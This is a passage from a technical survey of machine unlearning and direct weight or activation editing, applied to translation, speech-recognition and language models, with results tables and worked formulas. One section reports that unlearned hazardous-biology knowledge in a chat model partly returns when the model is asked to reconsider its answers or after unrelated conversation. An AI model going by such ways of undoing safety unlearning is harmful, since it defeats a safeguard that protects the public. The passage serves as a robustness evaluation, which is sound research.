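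*What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods for making code models stop suggesting outdated library functions. Gradient ascent strongly suppressed the old functions but disturbed other suggestions. Negative preference optimisation disturbed other suggestions less but was also less effective at suppressing the old functions. The best balance came from combining gradient ascent on the examples to be forgotten with ordinary training on retained examples. The largest of the three models tested had three billion weights.

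### Knowledge gap alignment

Neither loss estimates how a retrained model would behave on the forget set, so the developer has to guess when to stop. Wang and colleagues' knowledge gap alignment (KGA) is meant to supply that estimate. It needs a small set of new data, D_n, that is similar to the training data but was not used to train the original model. The developer trains two helper models with the same architecture as the original, one on D_n and one on the forget set. If either set is too small, the developer can also train that helper on some of the retained data.

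The original model has never seen D_n, and the first helper has. The distance between their predictions on D_n therefore shows how far apart two such models normally are. The first objective is to produce the same distance on the forget set, between the model being changed and the helper that trained on that set:

$$L_a = \sum_{y \in D_f,\; z \in D_n} \Big|\, \text{KL}\big(p_{*}(y) \,\|\, p_{f}(y)\big) - \text{KL}\big(p_{0}(z) \,\|\, p_{n}(z)\big) \Big|$$

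In this formula, y and z are examples paired at random, p₀ is the original model's predictions, p_* is those of the model being changed, and p_n and p_f are those of the helpers. Suppose the distance averages 2.0 on the new data and starts at 0.5 on the forget set, because both models were trained on those sentences. Training moves the forget-set distance towards the new-data distance and stops when the difference between them has shrunk from 1.5 to a tenth of that, or 0.15.

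The second objective keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original ones:

$$L_r = \sum_{x \in D_r} \text{KL}\big(p_{*}(x) \,\|\, p_{0}(x)\big)$$

Training minimises L_a + 0.1 L_r, so it pursues both aims at once.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on an encoder-decoder with 91 million weights, trained to translate German into English on a dataset of about 169,000 sentence pairs. They removed 100 pairs and compared BLEU scores on the test set and on the removed pairs. SISA used five shards. The "bad teacher" method trained the model to imitate a randomly initialised network on the removed pairs.

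| Model | BLEU on the test set | BLEU on the forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.0 | 47.2 |
| Retrained | 28.6 | 31.5 |
| SISA | 21.3 | 21.6 |
| Bad teacher | 28.1 | 0.0 |
| KGA | 28.4 | 29.4 |

The original model translated the 100 sentences much better than the test sentences because it had trained on them. The retrained model lost most of that advantage but still translated them well, as it would any unfamiliar German. KGA came within about two points of the retrained model on the 100 sentences and 0.2 on the test sentences. SISA is exact, but it lowered translation quality by more than seven points, which few users would accept. The bad teacher method left the model unable to translate the 100 sentences at all, though the retrained model could.

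KGA and retraining gave similar results on average, but they differed when Wang and colleagues chose forget sets by how well the original model had translated the training sentences. Retraining lowered BLEU on the removed sentences at every quality level. KGA lowered it for sentences the model had translated well but raised it for those it had translated worst, apparently because KGA moves the translation quality of all removed sentences towards that of unseen text.

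The amount of data KGA can remove is also limited. In a separate test on dialogue, quality on the test set dropped once the researchers had removed more than about 200 conversations, or 2,000 training examples. Retraining had no such limit. The researchers didn't measure KGA's limit for translation. KGA also needs the retained data, or a substitute for it, during unlearning.

### Forgetting more than a retrained model would

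Researchers often count any fall in performance on the forget set as progress, which rewards methods that push performance below that of a model retrained without those examples. Chen and Yang (2023), in *Unlearn What You Want to Forget*, tested unlearning on T5, a pretrained encoder-decoder, in versions with up to three billion weights. In one test, a model trained to summarise chat conversations had to forget all those involving particular speakers. Their method adds small "unlearning layers" to the frozen model and trains them to match the original model's outputs on retained data and move away from its outputs on the forget set.

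The table gives results for the larger T5 with 0.5% of the data removed. ROUGE-1 measures how many single words a summary shares with a human-written one.

| Method | ROUGE-1 on the test set | ROUGE-1 on the forget set | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.6 | 74.2 | – |
| Retraining | 52.8 | 50.4 | 23.5 |
| More training on retained data only | 53.3 | 60.2 | 23.2 |
| SISA | 51.7 | 49.4 | 20.8 |
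| Reversed gradient on the forget set | 50.6 | 44.3 | 23.1 |
| Unlearning layers | 53.6 | 41.0 | 16.8 |

Continued training on the retained data alone left much of the memorisation in place. The unlearning layers preserved test quality best but scored more than nine points below the retrained model on the forget set. They saved only 28% of the retraining time, though retraining presumably started from the pretrained T5, and repeating the pretraining would have taken far longer. The gap on the forget set was larger when the task was to label film reviews as positive or negative. The smaller T5, retrained without certain reviews, still labelled 92.5% of them correctly, while the version with unlearning layers managed 65.7%. Guessing would give about 50%.

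Failing on removed data in this way can reveal that a model once trained on them. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR*, Ok, Han and colleagues (2026) removed five speakers from a speech recogniser that had an audio encoder but, unlike Whisper, no separate decoder network. They measured word error rate on new recordings of those speakers and ran an attack that tries to tell from the model's internal activations whether it had trained on a speaker.

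| Model | Word error rate, removed speakers | Attack score, removed speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.9% | 60.1% |
| Retrained | 11.1% | 52.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 99.6% | 64.4% |
| Ok and colleagues' method | 9.6% | 52.6% |

Gradient ascent made the model useless to the five removed speakers and made the attack more successful, so a patient who withdrew consent would have lost the service without gaining any privacy. The paper's method locates speaker identity in the encoder's sixth layer, then trains the encoder to scatter the removed speakers' representations in that layer while still transcribing everyone else. The attack did no better on the resulting model than on the retrained one, and the model could still transcribe the five speakers.

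Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues (2025), in *Go Beyond Your Means*, consider a person who wants a speech recogniser to fail to transcribe them at all. A model retrained without their recordings would still transcribe that person's speech as it does any stranger's, so this is a request to delete a behaviour, although the researchers use unlearning methods for it. They worked with the smallest version of Whisper and, like anyone outside OpenAI, had only a small retain set.

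Two existing methods stopped the model from transcribing the target speaker but also made it fail on other speakers, raising the word error rate on a standard test from 11.1% to 85.9% and 100%. The proposed method, OrthoGrad, subtracts from the forget set's gradient any part that lies along the gradient of a retained example. If the forget gradient is (3, 4) and a retained example's gradient is (1, 0), the update uses only (0, 4), which to a first approximation leaves the loss on the retained example unchanged. Combined with LoRA and some ordinary training on the retained data, OrthoGrad gave a word error rate of 98.5% on new recordings of the target speaker and 14.0% on the standard test.

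### What takes the place of the removed data

Wang and colleagues also removed every training pair whose English side contained "sister". The original model translated "Schwester" as "sister", the retrained model as "Nurse", and the KGA model as "Girl". In a longer sentence, "Layma and her sisters" became "Layma and nurses" after retraining. "Schwester" can also mean "nurse" in German, so the retrained model probably still learned that translation from the remaining pairs.

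Removing other words gave mixed results. The model retrained without "energy" translated "Energiekrise" as "power crisis", which is acceptable. But it translated "Energiepflanzen", crops grown for fuel, as "Power plants", so a sentence about farming became one about electricity generation. The KGA model made the same mistake, and it translated "Energiekrise" as just "the crisis".

Both full retraining and KGA produced these errors, so a closer approximation of full retraining wouldn't prevent them. As with "yards", the new output depends on what the model learns from the remaining data.

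Liu and colleagues consider this freedom an advantage in their field. When a code model stops suggesting an outdated function, several other functions may work, and training it to suggest one particular replacement could suppress the rest. A privacy request is similar, since the person doesn't mind what the model writes as long as it doesn't come from their data. A complaint about "yards" is different because only one unit is correct.

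### Whether the ability is gone or hidden

A model that no longer produces an output may still be able to produce it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, studied this with small language models that write simple stories and had learned to include features such as a plot twist on request. They finetuned the models to stop writing twists, using three training methods at two learning rates, and then trained them on stories with twists again. For comparison, they gave the same training to a model that had never learned to write twists.

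In four of the six finetuned models, 31% to 69% of stories still had a twist, so the deletion had largely failed. The table shows the other two models, which started at the same level as the comparison model.

| Steps of training on twists | Twists removed, first model | Twists removed, second model | Never trained on twists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 81% | 44% |
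| 3,000 | 75% | 81% | 81% |

Any model can learn to write twists with enough training, so the evidence comes from how quickly the models relearned. After 300 steps, the models that had once been able to write twists were well ahead of those that never could, which suggests that finetuning had hidden the ability rather than removed it. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each may rest on only about 16 stories, and small differences mean little. In a second test that supports the same conclusion, a simple classifier could still detect twists from the finetuned models' internal activations, especially when the learning rate had been low.

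Jain and colleagues used finetuning rather than a dedicated unlearning method, but later evaluations of gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation found similar weaknesses. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) applied unlearning to two chat models until they scored no better than chance on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Asking one model, a version of Llama 3, to reconsider its answers raised its accuracy from about 25% to between 41% and 53%. The other model recovered much less. An earlier conversation on an unrelated subject also restored some of the Llama model's knowledge. Pan and Wang cite other work in which finetuning on harmless, unrelated data restored unlearned knowledge.

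They found that a method that disturbs the model's internal activations held up better, as did stronger versions of the other two methods. In both cases, the model also became less willing to change its answers when told they were wrong, so some of the apparent robustness may come from the model being less responsive.

Scholten and colleagues report that training a model against a correct answer can push that answer's probability unnaturally low, which lets an observer pick it out of a list, and can distort the probabilities of the same words in unrelated contexts. Their alternative method never trains on the answer to be forgotten. The model writes several answers to a sensitive question, a scoring rule favours those least like its original answer, and the model trains on the selected one. Repeating this gradually removes the original answer from the model's output.

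Hidden abilities matter most in a translation model when somebody trains it further. If unlearning has only suppressed "Meter", a customer who finetunes the model on their own manuals might bring the error back, even if the manuals don't contain it. Nobody has tested this on a translation model, and the relearning experiments described here all used decoder-only language models. Even *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2024), which used text from the multilingual translation benchmark FLORES-200, tested a decoder-only model with three billion weights.

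Few unlearning experiments of any kind have used large encoder-decoders. Wang and colleagues' largest translator had 251 million weights, the Whisper experiment used that model's smallest version, and the three-billion-weight T5 was tested on summarisation and classification. Ok and colleagues know of no earlier work that removed speakers from a speech recogniser while preserving its ability to transcribe them. A company with a large production translator would have to run its own comparison with a retrained model, perhaps on a smaller version, before telling anyone that their data no longer influence the translator.

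## Changing selected weights or activations directly

A developer can also directly change a small, selected part of a network, either by computing new weights or by altering the activations, the vectors the network computes as it processes an input. Raunak and Menezes proposed this to fix faults when the only evidence of them is a single bad output.

### Rank-one editing

Bau and colleagues introduced rank-one editing in 2020 for networks that generate images. Others then applied it to image classifiers and language models. The method treats a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix W, as a store of key-value pairs. The key k is the vector that enters the layer at some token, and the value is the vector Wk that comes out. To make the layer return a new value v for one key, the developer looks for the matrix that does so exactly while changing the values of other keys as little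 as possible. A formula gives the answer:

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v - Wk}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}$$

The vector v − Wk is the gap between the wanted value and the current one. C is computed from keys collected on ordinary text and records which directions those keys use most. The added matrix is one column times one row, so it has the same form as a LoRA of rank 1, but its entries come from a formula instead of training.

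Suppose W and C are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so the layer returns every input unchanged. The developer wants the key (1, 0) to give the value (0, 1). Then Λ = (−1, 1) and

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The key (1, 0) now gives (0, 1), and (0, 1) still gives (0, 1). But (1, 1), which used to come out unchanged, now gives (0, 2) because it overlaps with the edited key. In a real translator, most keys overlap at least slightly with the edited one, so an edit for one sentence can affect many others.

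The matrix C limits this damage. Suppose the edited key is (1, 1), and ordinary text uses the first direction much more than the second, so C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal. The input (1, 0) then receives a tenth of the correction and (0, 1) receives nine-tenths. Without C, each would receive half.

### Four edits to a translator

Raunak and Menezes were the first to try the method on an encoder-decoder. They take the key and the value from two sentences that share the mistranslated words. The negative example is "I live 10 yards away from here", and the positive example is a sentence in which the same model translates "yards" correctly. The edit changes a layer so that it turns the "yards" of the negative example into the "yards" of the positive one. The paper's text therefore implies that the key comes from the negative example and the value from the positive one. Its algorithm box reverses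 them, probably by mistake, since this would teach the model to repeat the mistranslation in the positive example.

The researchers edited only feed-forward layers in the encoder. To find the best layer for each fault, they tried the edit on each one, estimating C from 1,000 key-value pairs. The edit had an effect at only a few layers. They then repeated it at the best layer with 100,000 pairs (a million gave similar results). Finally, they set a random share of the update's entries to zero before adding it to W, a step they call edit-dropout.

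Before editing, the model failed on every test input and had a BLEU score of 32.9.

| Fault | Test inputs | Fixed | BLEU after the edit | BLEU without edit-dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looping hallucination | 1 | 100% | 32.1 | 28.4 |
| Memorised translation (Peru) | 10 | 80% | 31.6 | 19.0 |
| Dropped tag, "(DE)" | 10 | 100% | 29.8 | 17.4 |
| "Yards" as "Meter" | 10 | 20% | 32.6 | 31.2 |

Three of the four edits worked, each from one pair of examples. But the success rates are very uncertain, since eight successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The paper doesn't mention using separate inputs to choose the layer, so the rates may also be somewhat too high.

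Without edit-dropout, two of the edits lowered the model's BLEU score by more than 13 points. Even with it, restoring a dropped tag lowered the score by 3.1 points, which is far too much for fixing such a rare fault. They conclude that the method needs further constraints, such as a limit on how far the values may drift.

Raunak and Menezes suspect that the "yards" edit failed because the encoder represents the word almost identically in the good and bad sentences. They think an edit in the decoder would work better, but they did not test one. The formula supports their explanation of the failure, because if the two representations are nearly the same, v − Wk is close to zero and the edit hardly changes anything. That would also explain why this edit did the least damage.

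The paper compares these edits only with the unedited model, not with retraining or finetuning, so its results can't support its argument that direct editing is better than either. The nearest comparison comes from Sinitsin and colleagues' German–English translator, where a few ordinary training steps on one corrected output lowered BLEU by an average of 0.76 points. The four rank-one edits lowered BLEU by an average of 1.4 points. The models and test sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to prefer the rank-one formula.

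### Preparing a model for later edits

Sinitsin and colleagues reduced the damage by training the model in advance to tolerate corrections, a method they call Editable Training. At each training step, the program makes a trial correction to a copy of the weights and measures what happened. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{base}} + c_{\text{edit}}\,L_{\text{edit}} + c_{\text{loc}}\,L_{\text{loc}}$$

L_base is the ordinary training loss, and L_edit is positive if the correction did not take effect within the allowed number of steps. L_loc is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions on other inputs before and after the correction. The constants set the balance between the three. The program can compute how a correction's outcome depends on the starting weights, so training moves those weights to a point where corrections are quick and do little harm.

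In the translation test, if the wanted output has a log probability of −6 and the best alternative has −4, the program keeps adjusting the last decoder layer until the gap of 2 closes.

Editable Training reduced the average drop in BLEU per correction from 0.76 to 0.35 points, and to 0.17 when the corrections used smaller steps. BLEU before any correction stayed at 34.8. Sinitsin and colleagues don't report results for smaller steps without Editable Training, so the smaller steps alone may account for some of the second improvement.

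The developer has to make the model editable before complaints arrive. On a small image dataset, this made training about 2.5 times slower. For larger image classifiers, Sinitsin and colleagues instead finetuned an existing model, which took less than 48 hours on one consumer graphics card. Each correction then took under 150 milliseconds. The approach suits a company that trains its own model and expects to patch it often. A team that downloads someone else's model could try the finetuning version, but the researchers tested that only on images.

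A better update rule helped even without preparation. On the small image dataset, plain gradient descent raised the error rate by 3.8 percentage points per correction, while RMSProp, which scales the step for each weight separately, raised it by 1.8.

### Wrong-language and repeated translations

Rank-one editing requires the developer to specify which words are wrong, which isn't possible when the whole output is in the wrong language or never stops. In *Mitigating the Language Mismatch and Repetition Issues in LLM-based Machine Translation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model that control these two faults. When the prompt contained no sample translation, 45% of the model's English-to-German outputs were not in German.

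To find the attention heads that matter for translation, researchers gave a model ten sample translations with the target sentences shuffled so that they no longer matched their sources. They then replaced the output of one head at a time with its average output on correctly matched samples, and measured how much more probable the right translation became. A few of the 1,024 heads had a much larger effect than the rest. Adding the combined output of the top 32 to the model's activations cut wrong-language outputs in Chinese-to-English translation by 73%. It also lowered BLEU by 37% and, in prompts with one sample translation, made repetition nearly six times as common.

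To reduce repetition, they scored each neuron in the feed-forward layers by how much it contributed to writing a phrase for the second time, and excluded those that contributed just as much to writing it the first time. Setting the top five to zero reduced repetition by only 9%, but did no harm.

Both methods improved when the researchers kept only the heads or neurons found in all four translation directions. A component that matters only for Chinese to English is probably related more to that language pair than to the fault. The table compares the refined edit for wrong-language outputs with more familiar remedies, using scores calculated from the paper's percentage changes.

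| Method | English to German, wrong language | BLEU | Chinese to English, wrong language | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 45.2% | 12.6 | 4.9% | 17.1 |
| Edit to attention heads | 6.3% | 22.3 | 2.2% | 14.7 |
| Five sample translations in the prompt | 3.6% | 25.4 | 2.4% | 19.3 |
| LoRA | 2.1% | 27.1 | 1.0% | 18.3 |
| Full finetuning | 16.9% | 19.6 | 3.2% | 17.7 |

The edit removed most of the wrong-language outputs, but LoRA removed more and didn't lower BLEU in either translation direction. The edit is also hard to justify because adding one sample translation to the prompt worked better. The longer prompt made wrong-language outputs rare and brought English-to-German BLEU to 25.0 without changing the model.

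The case for editing is stronger when the aim is to reduce repetition. Of the four methods, only editing reduced repetition in every translation direction, by 19% to 39%, and it changed BLEU by less than one point. But repetition affected at most 1.5% of outputs to begin with, so the edit fixed no more than four translations in a thousand.

### Whisper's attention heads

A simple way to find the attention heads behind a fault is to mask, or switch off, one head at a time and check whether the fault becomes rarer. *Calm-Whisper* tested Whisper large-v3 this way on 8,732 clips of city noise. Each of the model's decoder layers has 20 self-attention heads. With no heads masked, the model wrote text for 99.97% of the clips.

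| Change | Noise clips with invented text | Word error rate, clear speech | Word error rate, harder speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| Masking heads 1, 6 and 11 | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
| Also masking head 0 | 28.91% | 15.87% | 21.39% |
| Finetuning heads 1, 6 and 11 | 15.51% | 2.19% | 4.13% |
| Finetuning the whole decoder | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |

Masking three heads removed most of the invented text but made recognition of clear speech noticeably worse. The researchers therefore kept the heads and finetuned only their weights, on 105 hours of noise and music with blank transcripts. After five passes, the model invented less text than with the heads masked and transcribed speech almost as well as before. Restricting the training to these heads mattered because three passes of the same training on the whole decoder destroyed the model's ability to transcribe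 speech.

The "three heads" are heads 1, 6 and 11 in every decoder layer, so the study trained 96 of the decoder's 640 heads. Heads with the same number in different layers have no particular connection, so searching each layer separately might find a smaller set. Masking also gives no simple ranking of the heads, since switching off head 1 alone worked better than switching off heads 1 and 11 together.

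The result is probably a little optimistic, because the researchers used the same noise clips to choose the heads and to test the finished model.

### Removing a direction from Whisper's activations

Another option is to leave all the weights alone and change the activations while the model runs. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, took 1,200 clips of everyday sounds and compared the decoder's activations on clips for which Whisper invented text with those on clips it correctly left blank. From the differences they extracted the few directions, r in number, that best separate the two groups. During transcription, they remove the part of each activation that lies along those directions:

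$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha\,(hB^{\top})B$$

Here h is the activation, the rows of B are the directions, and α sets how much to remove. If h is (3, 4), B is the single direction (1, 0) and α is 1, the result is (0, 4). For large-v3, the best setting was four directions at decoder layer 28.

Whisper already estimates the probability that a clip contains no speech, and discards its transcript when that probability exceeds 0.6. The projection works mainly by raising this estimate for noise. It also raises the estimate for some speech, so the researchers tested a gated version too, which first runs Whisper normally and applies the projection only if the estimate is at least 0.05.

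| Method | Voice-free clips with invented text (average of three datasets) | Word error rate, clear speech | Clear speech clips discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 47.2% | 4.06% | 0.04% |
| Projection on every clip | 0.85% | 12.95% | 10.50% |
| Gated projection | 4.09% | 6.17% | 2.86% |
| Separate speech detector (WhisperX) | 5.24% | 2.67% | 0% |

The directions came from one dataset but also worked on two others, so they seem to capture something general about how Whisper invents text. The gated version still raised the word error rate on clear speech by half. WhisperX, which uses a separate speech detector to remove the parts without speech before Whisper processes them, invented text only slightly more often and discarded no speech. It also divides recordings differently, which may explain some of its lower error rate. For most users the speech detector looks like the better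 choice. The projection is mainly useful where running a second program is impractical, or as evidence that a few directions in the decoder strongly affect how often Whisper invents text.

These rates aren't comparable with those from the attention-head study, which counted every non-empty output before any filtering. On the same city noise, Whisper's own filter had already lowered the starting rate to 76%.

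*AudioSAE* (2026) describes a simpler technique, called steering, that uses one direction. This direction is the difference between the average activations of two groups of non-speech clips, scaled to length one. Whisper's no-speech estimate determines which group each clip belongs to. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) also uses sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite an activation as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Developers hope that each number stands for one recognisable feature that they can adjust separately.

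A developer can make a similar change permanent by building it into a weight matrix. Replacing W with W − αuuᵀW weakens the matrix's output along the direction u, with no extra computation per input. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave language models this operation as a tool, along with access to their own weights and their graded answers to mathematics problems. The models could not use gradients or training. The largest, a Qwen model with 27 billion weights, found an edit that raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Fewer of its answers reached the length limit, and in one case the unedited model had repeated a single sentence 549 times. This resembles the repetition loops seen in translation models, though the study did not test translation.

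The method is still unreliable. The model submitted no edit in five of the first eight sessions that required it to test its edit on reserved problems. Smaller models in the same family either made no edit or made one that broke them. One with 9 billion weights fell from 47.5% accuracy to zero.

### Finetuning as an editor

Research on editing has mostly moved to language models, where the usual task is to change a fact, such as the name of a president. Finetuning did badly in these studies for years. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* that earlier researchers had applied it wrongly. They had trained on each edit until the model learned it, then moved on without returning to earlier ones, whereas ordinary finetuning goes through the whole set several times in small batches.

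The order of training made a large difference. When Llama 3 was trained on 1,000 edits one at a time, it retained 96% of the last 200 but only 51% of the first 200. Going through the full set repeatedly raised retention to at least 97% for every group of edits. With the same finetuning method, overall success rose from 75% to nearly 100% on Llama 3 and from 41% to 100% on a Mistral model. Larger batches also did less damage to general abilities than training on one example at a time.

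The researchers then searched for the best part of each model to train, and usually settled on a single feed-forward matrix. With 3,000 edits, their method had the highest success rate in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 34 percentage points. In most combinations, each edit took well under a second, compared with roughly ten seconds for methods descended from rank-one editing. After they made 100,000 edits to a Qwen model with 72 billion weights, it gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, and 57.6% of the time when they rephrased the question. Its average score on general tests fell from 64.8 to 62.5.

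Yang and colleagues did not measure locality, the share of unrelated answers that stay the same. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) did measure it, and the results were much less favourable. The table gives that paper's scores for Llama 3 after 3,000 edits from CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts. ROME is a rank-one editor for language models, and AlphaEdit is a later version that restricts changes to directions the preserved keys hardly use.

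| Method | Edits that worked | Rephrased questions | Locality | General abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 0.9 | 1.2 | 100 | 62.1 |
| ROME | 15.4 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 17.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 80.3 | 59.4 | 15.8 | 25.5 |
| Yang and colleagues' finetuning | 99.8 | 55.8 | 1.9 | 41.9 |
| KLOD | 99.7 | 47.4 | 44.8 | 60.8 |

With finetuning, nearly every edit took effect, but almost all the unrelated answers changed too, with a locality of 8.1 on a Qwen model. Fewer unrelated answers changed on a set of ordinary questions and answers, where locality was 51 and 69 on the two models.

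Jeong and colleagues trace part of this to the usual loss, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the new answer without controlling the probabilities of other tokens. Their alternative, KLOD, stops raising the answer's probability at 0.85 and keeps the remaining tokens in their original proportions. Suppose a translation model gives "Meter" 0.60, "Fuß" 0.25, "Yards" 0.10 and everything else 0.05. After an ideal KLOD edit to make it answer "Yards", that token would have 0.85, "Meter" 0.10, "Fuß" 0.04 and the rest 0.01. KLOD also keeps predictions at earlier positions close to the original ones. It preserved far more unrelated answers than any other method in the comparison, but more than half still changed.

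Some evidence favours direct editing over finetuning. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares the two on models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. At about the same level of side effects, direct edits carried over to rephrased questions substantially better than finetuning did. Making 500 edits took about 70 minutes on one graphics processor, and the model's general score went from 76.3 to 76.2. The finetuning method tightly limited how far the weights could move, which may be one reason it generalised poorly.

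None of these studies edits a dedicated translation model. Facts have short, fixed answers, which makes it easy to check whether an edit worked. The closest equivalent in translation is a required term. The results on locality suggest checking unrelated sentences individually after any large batch of terminology edits.

### Many edits in succession

Complaints arrive over months, so a developer who patches each one separately makes many edits to the same matrix. The small example shows how they interfere. The first edit made (1, 0) give (0, 1), with the side effect that (1, 1) gave (0, 2). Suppose someone complains about that, and the developer applies the formula again to make (1, 1) give (1, 1) as it used to. The matrix becomes

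$$W'' = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second complaint is fixed, but (1, 0) now gives (0.5, 0.5), which undoes half of the first correction. A matrix that swaps the two coordinates satisfies both requests, and the developer would have found it by solving for both at once.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, measured the same difference on Llama 3. MEMIT, which extends the rank-one formula to many edits, and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 successive edits, and the model lost earlier edits and general language ability. However, 10,000 edits still worked when applied as one batch. This affects the dispute over finetuning because Yang and colleagues trained on all their edits together but compared the result with methods that received theirs in sequence, so part of the advantage they found may come from joint training.

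The same paper derives an update that, after each new edit, produces the same matrix as making all the edits so far in a single batch. The update keeps a running total of the keys edited so far, so the developer doesn't have to store every earlier request. Rounding errors can still build up over a long series of edits.

Another cause of collapse is that the edited weights keep growing. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, show that when C is the identity, each edit changes the squared size of the matrix (the sum of its squared entries) by a simple amount:

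$$\|W_n\|^2 = \|W_{n-1}\|^2 + \frac{\|v_{\text{new}}\|^2 - \|v_{\text{old}}\|^2}{\|k\|^2}$$

In the first small example, the old and new values both had length 1, so the matrix's squared size stayed at 2. If the new value had been (0, 2), the squared size would have risen to 5. In a language model, the editor computes larger new values when the matrix is larger, and these enlarge the matrix further, so it grows roughly exponentially. The remedy is to rescale every new value to a fixed length measured on the original model.

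With this change, Llama 3 had a success rate of 98% after 20,877 successive edits, compared with 51% for MEMIT. However, its score for preserving other facts fell from 90 before editing to 60.

The two papers differ on how fast the weights grow. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* derives at most linear growth for editors that ignore earlier edits, but it assumes that the gap between the target and current values stays bounded. The feedback measured in the other paper would break that assumption. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) also finds that plain finetuning, MEMIT and AlphaEdit often collapse over 20,000 edits. It tests sequences of up to 500,000 edits on methods that normalise their updates. Most of the alternatives had failed or become too slow to run by that length.

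For a translation model with a few dozen known faults, the simplest protection is to keep a list of all the requested corrections. When a new request arrives, the developer adds it to the list and solves for the whole list again, starting from the original weights. This takes little compute for a rank-one formula or a small finetune, and the developer can withdraw a correction by deleting it from the list and solving again.

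Edits also have to survive later training. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) tested 254 combinations of models, editing methods and finetuning settings, counting the edits that worked before finetuning and failed afterwards. Finetuning tended to weaken edits, though how many survived varied between combinations. A customer's own finetuning could therefore bring "Meter" back in an edited translator, as it could in an unlearned one. If the vendor supplies its list of corrections with the model, the customer can reapply them after finetuning and test each one.
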